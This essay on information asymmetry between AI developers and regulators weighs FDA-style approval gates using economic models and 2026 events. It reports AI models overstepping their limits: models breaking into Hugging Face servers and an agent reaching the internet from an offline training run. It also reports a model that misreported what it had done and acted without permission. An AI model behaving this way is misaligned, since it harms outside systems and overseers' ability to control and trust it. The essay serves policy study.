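# Information asymmetry between AI developers and regulators, and how approval gates can reduce it

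## What is an approval gate, and what does a regulator need to know?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The same model can draft a contract or find a security hole in a program. A handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A government that wants to limit the harm these models may do has to decide whether a given model is safe enough to release, and on what conditions. The company that built the model has most of the information relevant to that decision.

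An approval gate, one proposed remedy for information asymmetry, is a point in a product's development or sale that a company may pass only when a regulator judges the evidence sufficient. The best-known gates belong to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has reviewed new drugs before sale since 1938. Most proposals for AI borrow from the FDA.

### Hidden facts and hidden actions

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. Economists call it hidden information when those facts concern the thing itself, as when the seller of a used car knows that the engine burns oil and the buyer cannot tell. If the facts concern conduct, the term is hidden action. For example, an insurer cannot watch how carefully its customers drive.

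AI regulators face both hidden facts and hidden actions. What a model can do is a hidden fact. *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of FDA-style oversight by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, cites reports that people used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write code for phishing, the theft of personal data by deception. Before release, only people with access to the model could have checked for that ability. How carefully a company tested and secured its model is a hidden action. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that a developer may never write down the details of its internal tests, so a regulator would have no document to request.

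The right remedy depends on what information the regulator lacks. A regulator with a week's access to a model can measure the model's hacking skill directly. It needs records, interviews and inspections to find out how many earlier tests the company ran and set aside, or who could have copied the model in the meantime.

Some of what regulators need to know is unknown to developers too. Stein and Dunlop quote Anthropic admitting that it did not know how to train systems to reliably behave well. Requiring a company to report what it knows cannot fill such a gap, though requiring it to run tests may lead it to look for an answer.

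### What a regulator would want to know, stage by stage

Dunlop told Hendrix (2023) in the interview *An FDA for AI?* that a gate gives a regulator "high value information" before a risk spreads. A simple test of a fact's value is whether learning it would change the regulator's decision. Different facts pass this test at different points in a model's life.

A model's life begins with a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips use a very large body of text and other data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Before the run, a regulator would want to know that it is coming, what the company expects the model to be capable of, and how the company will protect the weights, since anyone who copies them has the model. The answers would help the regulator decide whether the run should go ahead under the proposed security, and whether other parts of government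 should prepare. Stein and Dunlop's main example of information asymmetry is that governments had no such warning of ChatGPT, so schools and universities had to work out their response to machine-written homework after its release.

Developers then train the model further on smaller, selected sets of examples, so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had spent more than six months evaluating and adjusting GPT-4 after its initial training, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing. A regulator would want test results from before and after this work. A thief, or a user who had got around the safeguards, would have a version without the refusals, so that version's abilities should determine how strong the company's security must be. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal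 audit function* (2025) recommends that auditors' evidence include copies of the weights saved at set points in training, which they could use to check that the company dealt with known problems before deployment.

Internal deployment, a developer's use of the model within the company, usually comes next and can last weeks or months before any public release (*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that companies increasingly use these models to automate AI research itself, with little outside oversight. They propose that developers disclose the model's capabilities, its uses inside the company, the safety measures around it, and how the company governs all this. With those facts, a regulator could decide whether the model may write and run code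 on the company's own systems, and under whose supervision, but a gate placed just before sale would come too late for that decision.

At release, the most valuable evidence is the full record of testing, including unfavourable results. Much of this evidence comes from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The regulator has the most options at this stage. It can allow general release, limit access to a small group of vetted users, require another safeguard, or refuse release.

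An AI product can change after release, because other people train the model further or wrap it in software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, cited Auto-GPT to the Senate subcommittee as an example. This open-source software from outside OpenAI gave AI systems access to source code and the internet. When a model has been modified, the regulator needs to know what changed and whether the old test results still hold, because that determines whether an existing approval covers the new version.

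Finally, other companies build products on the model. Stein and Dunlop imagine software that allocates doctors' time according to the symptoms patients describe. A health regulator deciding whether to permit, restrict or withdraw this product would want to know which model it uses, how it performs on real patients and what has gone wrong so far. Carpenter and Ezell warn that such companies often lack the skill, money and access to the developer's private information needed to test thoroughly. The health regulator may therefore need information from the model's developer, even though the developer has not applied to it for approval.

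Information about a model can lose most of its usefulness from one stage to the next. For example, evidence that a model is good at phishing can justify delaying its release or changing the terms. Once the weights are public, that evidence can only help victims defend themselves.

### Testing joined to a veto

Stein and Dunlop define a gate as a point where a company must supply enough evidence of safety and efficacy before it may take the next step. Efficacy means that the product does what it is meant to do. A gate just before sale or release is usually called pre-market approval. Stein and Dunlop say a gate should come late enough for a risk to be identifiable, but before the risk has spread.

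Ezell and Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, call the wider regime approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to test its product before some later activity, such as selling it, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may carry out all or part of that activity. Approval regulation must include both the required tests and a decision based on them. Many laws require tests but let the company proceed whatever the results, and many others restrict entry to a market without requiring any experiment.

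Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) gives the example of a company that wants to sell a self-driving system. The company would have to show, with 95 per cent statistical confidence, that the system has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American roads in 2012. The agency would help design the studies. It could also approve the system for motorways alone and penalise its sale for use on other roads.

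Several weaker or broader arrangements resemble a gate.

| Arrangement | What the company must do | Who judges the evidence | Power to stop the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the government that a step is coming | Nobody | None |
| Disclosure rule | Report or publish stated facts, such as test results | Whoever reads them | None |
| Self-certification | Check the product against a standard and declare that it conforms | The company | None in advance; penalties for a false declaration |
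| Company licence | Show that the organisation is fit for a kind of work | The regulator | Refusal or withdrawal of the licence, which affects all the work it covers |
| Approval gate | Test the product and submit the results | The regulator | Refusal for that product or that step |

A single training run could fall under several of these in turn. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes one such sequence. At first, companies would only have to notify the government of large planned runs. Later, they would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually, the regulator might have to approve particular runs in advance, and only this last requirement would be an approval gate.

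Existing and proposed rules for AI mostly fall in the upper rows of the table. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government. A draft bill in the US House would require large developers to report critical safety incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be assessed against standards before they go into use, but providers assess most of these systems themselves. Even a government review before release is not necessarily a gate. In May 2026 the White House was considering a review of new models that would not necessarily hold any of them back. Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful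 oversight.

An approval gate also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that a product is safe enough. If the developer provides no evidence, that counts against it. In the Hendrix interview, Dunlop gave an example of the opposite arrangement, the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute had early access to new models, but it was then responsible for finding the dangers.

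A veto by itself does nothing about a laboratory or model that the regulator doesn't know about. In a 2007 mathematical model of drug approval, Carpenter and the political scientist Michael Ting assumed that the firm starts with a better estimate of its product's quality, but that both sides observe every experiment. The firm therefore starts with private information but takes no hidden actions. Carpenter and Ezell concede that this is a simplification even for drugs, and they doubt that it fits AI. A regulator might not know that a laboratory exists, or might know of it but miss some of its tests. It might approve a model and never see the modified version. Even if it sees every test, it might be misled because the tests failed to detect a dangerous behaviour.

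### From "An FDA for Algorithms" to foundation models

Tutt, a US Department of Justice lawyer writing in a personal capacity, made the proposal before general-purpose chatbots existed. The article deals with self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and running power grids. Tutt argues that lawsuits and prosecutions come too late for systems whose failures are hard to foresee, hard to trace to anyone and occasionally grave. The agency would sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are and leave the great majority alone. Its proposed powers started with standard-setting and disclosure, and pre-market approval was among the most aggressive.

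The idea reached a much larger audience on 16 May 2023, at the Senate hearing where Altman and Marcus appeared. When asked for specific rules, Marcus's first proposal was a safety review like the FDA's before any wide deployment. He later said that a company should have to show outside scientists why the benefits exceed the harms. Altman proposed an agency that would license work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also proposed set tests before deployment and independent audits, so his plan combined a licence with something close to a gate. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular uses of AI. Senator Coons replied that those regulators lack money and many of the necessary legal powers.

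None of the witnesses explained in any detail how drug regulation would carry over to AI, and Stein and Dunlop tried to do so that December. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 20 experts from industry, universities, think tanks and government. They compared foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, mainly with the FDA's highest risk class of medical devices, in particular medical software.

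Stein and Dunlop credit five features of FDA oversight with reducing risk. Scrutiny rises with the danger and novelty of the product. The agency deals directly with developers from early development until after the product is on the market. It has wide access to information, including trial results, patient data and in some cases internal emails. The burden of proof lies with the developer. The agency also balances safety against access to new products, which over the decades has helped it keep public acceptance and gain further powers from Congress. In their account, the agency learns through its contact with developers and access to information, and the burden of proof gives companies a reason to teach it. A former FDA chief counsel told them that because industry must demonstrate safety, "there is interest in educating the FDA about the technology."

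These interviews are good evidence of how people who know the system think it works. They are weaker evidence that any one feature causes the result, since we cannot tell from them what the FDA would have known without that feature. Stein and Dunlop say they did not try to establish whether the FDA's approach is the best one for AI.

Early in 2024 the AI Now Institute, an American research group, published a memo from a meeting of former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists, who did not agree on everything. The memo describes the FDA as producing information as much as protecting safety, because requiring companies to do research and document it made a once opaque industry easier to understand. It also says that a regulator's power may be greatest just before a product enters the market, because that is when a company has the most reason to comply.

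The AI Now memo disagrees with Stein and Dunlop about where to put the gate. Tutt could name an accident rate because a self-driving system has one job, but a foundation model has no fixed job. The memo doubts that anyone could list a foundation model's possible harms in advance and test for them, so it finds FDA-style review better suited to finished applications. Stein and Dunlop want a gate for the foundation model as well, because a fault there can pass into every product built on it. Since there is no ready standard to test the model against, they propose starting with light approval requirements and strict transparency duties, then tightening the approval requirements as the regulator learns what to ask for.

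## Why do regulators know less than developers about advanced AI?

The regulator in Stein and Dunlop's plan would begin by knowing rather little, because companies have commercial and legal reasons to withhold information and many important events happen inside them before any release. Governments also lack the staff, money and computing power to find things out independently. Even developers don't know some of the facts, because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

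### What companies choose to publish

A developer knows what data went into its model, how much computing power the training took and which tests the model failed. Data and training methods are trade secrets that could save a competitor a good deal of work. Test results carry a legal risk, since a record that the company knew of a danger before release would help anyone who later sued over it. A company that publishes more than its competitors takes these risks alone. Carpenter and Ezell note that many developers hesitate to share information about their proprietary models, and that their documentation is inconsistent and incomplete.

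Researchers from Stanford and other American universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies each year on how much they make public. For the first edition, in October 2023, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues checked ten developers against 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour. The average score was 37 out of 100. It rose to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, which scores 13 companies on their flagship models.

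The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 is hard to interpret. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators, so companies faced different questions. The researchers also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI got only 14 points, as reported in Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31, which the added companies cannot explain, though the new questions might explain part of it. The level is clearer than the trend, with the average company earning fewer than half the points on the current questions.

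Companies disclose least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use the models after release and the effects of that use. A regulator would want all of this. Computing power roughly indicates how capable a model is likely to be, and the training data would help show whether a model had already seen the questions in a test. Publishing a model's weights does not ensure that this information is disclosed. Exame lists DeepSeek and Meta among the developers of open models with low scores.

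Scores also vary widely around the average. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters, around 75, 35 and 15 points. IBM scored highest, with 95, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. On what goes into training, such as data and computing power, the four companies that sell to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Perhaps business customers ask harder questions before they buy, although four companies are too few to prove it. IBM's score shows that a company can publish most of the information the index covers and stay in business. It is weaker evidence about the developers of the most capable models, whose secrets are worth more to competitors.

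The index covers only public disclosure, so a company with a low score could still brief a government in confidence. But companies do not always answer voluntary requests. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, published a safety ranking of nine AI companies. Four of them (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) had not replied to its survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. They might well reply to a ministry, which, unlike a think tank, has official standing.

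Outsiders who gain access to a developer may be unable to share what they learn. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but they worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose those passages independently. Some of these terms exist because AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could carry proprietary information to competitors. But a regulator or anyone else who reads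 only the summary still knows much less than OpenAI.

### What happens before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills internally when the models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes OpenAI's description of one of them as "an even more capable prerelease model". Hugging Face detected and announced the intrusion. The following week, after an investigation, OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. The public learned what this unreleased model could do because it had broken into another company.

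The next month OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In this kind of training, a model earns rewards for good results. Its largest planned run remained on hold. The company also introduced automated monitoring. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), an alert should reach internal teams within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity, and they must pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A regulator would normally hear of such a decision only after the company had made it.

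A second pause followed in September. On the 20th, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task) reached the live internet from a training run that OpenAI had meant to keep offline. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Training restarted on 1 October, after the company had strengthened its defences. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so anyone who relied on that announcement would have learned of the restart 22 days late.

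OpenAI says it decided when to stop and what it would have to verify before starting again. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. These reviews are close to approval gates, except that the company runs them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

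Around the end of September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it would go ahead with tasks without asking permission. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not part of the September pause, which covered its most capable models. So the company had at least two levels of unreleased models, its next product and more capable ones, and a regulator that examined only what was on sale would have seen neither.

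Employees and invited evaluators can tell outsiders about such events, but a dispute at OpenAI showed how uncertain their position is. On 9 October, the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact at OpenAI for METR, which the company had earlier brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

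The researchers gave their account in public posts and a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Korbak said the company had told him, orally and without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the letter says that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warned that the remaining staff would be afraid to raise concerns or work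 closely with outside groups.

In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also referred to a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, but did not say what the breach was. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

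The public evidence doesn't establish which of these accounts is correct. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's first description would fit anything from a pretext for removing whistleblowers to misconduct that left the company no choice. The letter also included a request for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If employees don't know the limits, cautious ones will probably tell evaluators less, even if OpenAI's version is entirely correct.

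In late September, key people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and elsewhere published a paper on the automation of AI research, which they thought might be imminent. They called on the government to gain insight into it quickly. To do so, the government would need people who understand the work.

### Staff, money and computing power

CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre, receives $10 million a year, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, receives substantially more. Fortune reports expert estimates that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of computing power to investigate a single incident. The upper estimate is one and a half times CAISSI's annual budget.

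Computing power matters because developers now use AI to test AI. OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or get past other security boundaries. To repeat this test, a government would need enough computing power to run many agents at once. It would also need models of similar strength, and the developer controls access to those.

A small team can still learn a lot if the company cooperates. METR and Redwood wrote 61 pages in three weeks with only two researchers, because OpenAI let them see its code and talk to its staff. The right to that kind of access might help a body as small as CAISSI more than a moderately larger budget would.

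Salaries make it hard for public bodies to keep experts. In American universities, the median professor of philosophy, political science or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000, depending on the field. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much, according to *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026). Hashim suspects that access attracts experts even more than money does. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, joined OpenAI in June 2026 after arguing that people have to join a company to see the most advanced work. The information gap is therefore self-reinforcing, because the people best able to explain AI to a government have to leave public life to keep up with it.

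Bank supervision is a much larger effort. Using US labour statistics, Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners working for government agencies in May 2022. Every quarter, regulators observe hundreds if not thousands of indicators for each bank, including what a bank holding company spends on consultants and outside lawyers. Regulators also often require banks and drug companies to have a compliance or regulatory affairs department, which produces data and explains the firm to the agency. AI developers have had less reason to build such departments, although by 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had staff who documented how the company assessed catastrophic risks. Carpenter and Ezell argue that governments know so little about the AI industry partly because they have not regulated it.

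A government can acquire a veto before it can judge the evidence. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and Altman told his staff that officials would approve early access customer by customer. Hashim, who supported the intervention, noted that the government had no defined standard for when a model is safe to release. Axios reported that the delay was partly to let officials finish building their framework for testing models.

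### Unseen laboratories, tests and modified models

In the worst of the four situations that Carpenter and Ezell describe, the regulator never learns that a laboratory exists. Drug companies can hardly hide this way, because patients want insurers to pay for their medicines, and insurers pay only for products on an approved list. AI has no equivalent, but large training runs require a lot of money, electricity and specialised hardware, so the companies that rent out computing power may notice them even if the laboratory says nothing. That protection weakens as more efficient methods make training cheaper, or if a small group can get dangerous abilities by modifying someone else's model.

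A regulator may know which laboratory is developing a model but see only some of the test results. Suppose an unsafe model has a one in ten chance of passing a test. If the company runs the test ten times, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A regulator that sees only the pass will think the model much safer than it would if it also saw the failures. An AI developer can run tests on its own computers without telling anyone. A drug company would struggle to hide a trial, because each molecule under study is registered with the FDA and outside hospitals, scientists and statisticians take part.

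A regulator may miss a modified model partly because it is hard to define what counts as a new one. The FDA can pool data from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but two AI products that share a base model may behave quite differently after further training. For example, OpenAI hopes to train the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra further and build later GPT-6 models on it. Regulators could not tell from the unfavourable results for GPT-6.1 Astra whether those later models had the same faults. When another company modifies a model, the original developer may not know about the changes either.

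Carpenter and Ezell do not treat a famous laboratory with a model that no outsider has seen as a separate case. OpenAI was in this position in September 2026. This gap in the government's knowledge is probably the easiest to close, because the government already knows whom to ask. In all these cases somebody has the missing facts, and a duty to report them would help if the regulator could enforce it.

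### What nobody knows yet

In Carpenter and Ezell's last situation, where the tests themselves miss a danger, the developer has read the same results as the regulator and may be just as mistaken. This is shared ignorance rather than information asymmetry, because no informed party could give the regulator the answer.

Developers and regulators are often both ignorant of an AI model's abilities, because developers do not design those abilities one by one. They choose the data, model size and training method, and find out afterwards what the model can do. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), an early policy paper that OpenAI published, says that frontier models are hard to regulate partly because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly.

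In a recent example, OpenAI trained a model to work on hard problems for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and later restored limited access.

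Before the internal use began, neither OpenAI nor regulators knew about these failures, so even an honest report would have left them out. The information asymmetry began once employees had seen the failures, because OpenAI then knew something that governments might not. A duty to report would have been useful from then on. OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026, but it could have chosen to wait.

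The September incident shows the same limit to disclosure. OpenAI had prepared a safety case for its training, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in the network restrictions. A regulator that received the safety case on 19 September would also have received OpenAI's mistake. During the pause, the company set teams of agents to attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws. Requiring such an exercise before training could have revealed these flaws earlier, though it might have missed the gap that the incident exposed.

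Required tests work best when people already know what to look for. Drug regulators know that many medicines can damage the liver, and they have established ways to measure how often this happens and how severe it is. AI regulators often lack such knowledge. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two degrees of ignorance. In the first, described by the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. For example, a regulator might be able to describe AI-assisted cyberattacks but not say how likely a serious one is. Further testing and experience may gradually make it possible to estimate such probabilities. In the second, which the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty, people cannot even list all the possible events.

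Tests do little to reduce radical uncertainty because someone has to think of a danger before testing for it. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis covered bad economic scenarios, but none included a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake of imposing the strictest possible rule because someone has imagined a catastrophe. OpenAI found its long-running model's failures by monitoring a limited group as they used it for real work. A regulator could require a similar period of monitored use, which may reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for, although it would expose the people and systems around the model to those dangers first.

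## Why would a gate bring out more information than a request or a disclosure rule?

When a developer has the missing facts, a government can ask for them, order the company to publish them, or withhold approval until the company provides them. A well-known argument in economics implies that asking is unnecessary, because a company's silence reveals that it has bad news.

### Silence as bad news

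Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the argument with boxes of apples. Customers can tell from a box's size that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller is not allowed to lie but can be vague. If the label promises "at least six apples", customers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who foresees this reasoning does best to always print the true number.

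Economists call this process unravelling. The sellers with the fullest boxes label them first. Customers then expect less of the unlabelled boxes, which gives the sellers with the next fullest boxes a reason to label theirs too, until only the empty boxes have no label. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses which data a decision-maker will see. One of his examples was a regulated firm facing its regulator. The regulator should assume the worst about anything the firm withholds, so the firm does best to disclose everything.

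AI companies do not disclose everything, as their low scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index show. The argument depends on conditions that AI often fails to meet. As Hotz and Xiao restate them, the company must be able to disclose facts verifiably and at negligible cost. Grossman gave the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. Nobody could easily check the claim, and the doctor could not explain a contribution to ulcer research without putting the patient through years of medical school. A developer that only calls its model safe is in much the same position. Milgrom also assumed that the regulator can detect withholding. In another version of his game, the firm reports the results that favour its case and withholds the rest.

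Optional tests also undermine the argument. Grossman's customers know that the seller has counted the apples, but if developers may choose whether to test, a silent developer may have a bad result or no result, and the regulator can't tell which. Suppose that 70 per cent of AI models are safe, that half of all developers run a perfectly accurate test, and that those with good results publish them. The remaining models are either untested or failed the test, and about 54 per cent of them are safe. A regulator that took silence as proof of danger would therefore be wrong about more than half of them.

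A disclosure rule can discourage testing. Suppose customers would pay $100 million for a model they knew to be safe, nothing for one they knew to be unsafe, and $70 million for an untested model with a 70 per cent chance of being safe. A developer that tests the model and must publish the result has a 70 per cent chance of earning $100 million and otherwise earns nothing. That averages $70 million, minus the cost of the test, so the developer would earn more on average by not testing. Real developers also test to find and fix faults, so the effect may be small, but it is a reason to require testing as well as publication.

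Even under a rule that requires both, a government can't walk away from the sale as Grossman's customers can. Officials may think the worst of a developer whose results are poor or confusing, but the developer can still release the model. An approval gate lets the regulator withhold permission to release it. Missing evidence leads to refusal, so Milgrom's sceptical reading of silence becomes the legal default. AI's customers can also refuse to buy, but they have little reason to when the danger is to somebody else. For example, a person who wants help with a spreadsheet may not mind that the same model helps thieves write phishing emails.

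Grossman also considered warranties, which need no regulator. When quality is too costly to verify but a breakdown is easy to observe, the seller can offer a warranty, and customers can treat anything less than a full one as a bad sign. This might work for AI failures that a customer notices and the developer can afford to pay for, but it would do much less about harm to people who aren't customers, or about losses larger than the developer's assets.

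### What changes when a company needs permission

Economists, statisticians and political scientists have modeled mathematically how a company behaves when it cannot sell without approval. In the three main theories here, the company pays for the tests and the regulator decides whether to approve the product. The theories differ in what each side knows at the start.

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a company that has a better estimate of its product's quality than the regulator does. The company can run up to two tests, each of which costs money and produces a public pass or fail. It then either pays to apply for approval or gives up.

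Public tests don't remove the company's advantage. Suppose the company privately rates its product at either 4 or 3 out of 10, and the regulator wants at least 4.1. By the theory's formula, one successful test raises the better product to about 4.5 and the weaker one to about 3.6. The regulator would like to approve only the better product, but it sees the same success in both cases. If better products are scarce, the regulator does best to approve only some of these applications, at a rate that leaves a company with the weaker product no better off for applying.

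The gate still helps. Companies with the worst products don't apply, and the regulator can "skim" the best from a group that it would have rejected as a whole. But the regulator cannot screen out products just below its standard, so it approves some that it shouldn't and rejects some good ones. Carpenter and Ting point out that neither error would occur if the regulator knew the company's private estimate and could run its own experiments. The remaining mistakes therefore come from information asymmetry that the gate doesn't remove.

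Data on American drug development fit the idea that companies screen out many drugs before the regulator decides. Of 16,723 drugs that had reached human trials and had reliable records, companies submitted 2,789 to the FDA, about one in six. Some of the others were still in development, and companies would have dropped many of the rest even without a regulator.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) assumes a wider gap. The company knows whether its drug works, while the regulator doesn't even know how common ineffective drugs are. In the paper's example, a trial costs $10 million, and effective drugs pass 80 per cent of the time and ineffective ones 5 per cent. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug can expect to earn only $5 million from the trial, so it doesn't apply, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth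 $1 billion and the test stays the same, that company can expect to earn $50 million, so it applies. If there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 per cent of approved drugs then do not work.

A company that applies with a bad product loses money on average when the chance of a false pass, multiplied by the profit from approval, is less than the cost of applying. Bates and colleagues proved that a regulator who doesn't know how many bad applicants exist must meet this condition to get the best worst-case outcome. They also checked simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming trial costs of $50 million. Requiring two successful trials would deter a company from submitting a placebo worth $10 billion if approved, but not one worth $100 billion. If one success in two trials were enough, the $10 billion placebo would earn an average of $444 million.

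*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) emphasises that companies' attitudes to risk matter too. Any gate that deters a company with a bad product will also deter a more cautious company with a bad product, but it may deter some cautious companies with good products as well.

The worry with using this theory for AI is that the cost of applying could be small compared with the profit. If a developer expects to earn $10 billion from a model and the tests cost $10 million, a bad model's chance of passing would have to be below one in a thousand to deter the developer from applying. A regulator could add a fee, but no fee would deter a developer that sincerely believes its unsafe model is safe, and developers often know no more than anyone else about what a new model can do.

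Test results also arrive over time, so an applicant can stop testing when the results happen to look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, worked out which rules still deter bad products when the applicant may stop at any time. In one scheme, the regulator keeps a running score of the evidence. The score starts at 1, and its formula gives a bad product at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10 and at most a one in a hundred chance of ever reaching 100. With an entry cost of $10 million, the regulator could grant a limited release worth $50 million at a score of 10, and a wider one worth a further $500 million at a score of 100. A bad product would earn at most $5 million on average from each release, so the applicant could not expect to profit after the entry cost. This guarantee holds only if every result goes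 into the score.

### When a weaker gate is better

The model in Henry and Ottaviani's *Research and the Approval Process* (2019) gives the company no information advantage over the regulator. Both sides begin with the same belief about the product and see every result. The company pays for research and profits from approval whether the product is good or bad. Because both sides have the same information, the model isolates a separate question about how much evidence anyone chooses to produce.

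Suppose the public gains 1 from the approval of a good product and loses 9 from the approval of a bad one, so it breaks even at 90 per cent confidence that the product is good. If the company can apply only once and the regulator must answer immediately, the company will stop testing as soon as confidence reaches 90 per cent. The regulator will approve the product, and the public will gain nothing on average. Henry and Ottaviani compare this arrangement to the early twentieth century, when American doctors could decline to endorse a drug but could not demand more research.

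A regulator that can answer "not yet" will hold out for more than 90 per cent, because it benefits from further evidence and doesn't pay for it. The US law of 1938 gave the FDA roughly this power. But a higher standard puts approval further away, so the company gives up sooner after disappointing results, and some good products never reach the market. Both sides gain if the regulator commits in advance to a slightly lower standard than it would otherwise insist on, because the company then persists for longer. Henry and Ottaviani suggest that the FDA has been able to make such commitments since 1962.

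Their comparison of the three arrangements is less favorable to gates. If research and delay cost nothing, a regulator with a fixed standard makes no mistakes, while a single take-it-or-leave-it application from the company leads to too many harmful approvals. But when research or delay is expensive enough, society does better with the single application. The regulator in this theory ignores the company's costs and profits, so it asks for too much evidence, which delays some good products and leads companies to abandon others.

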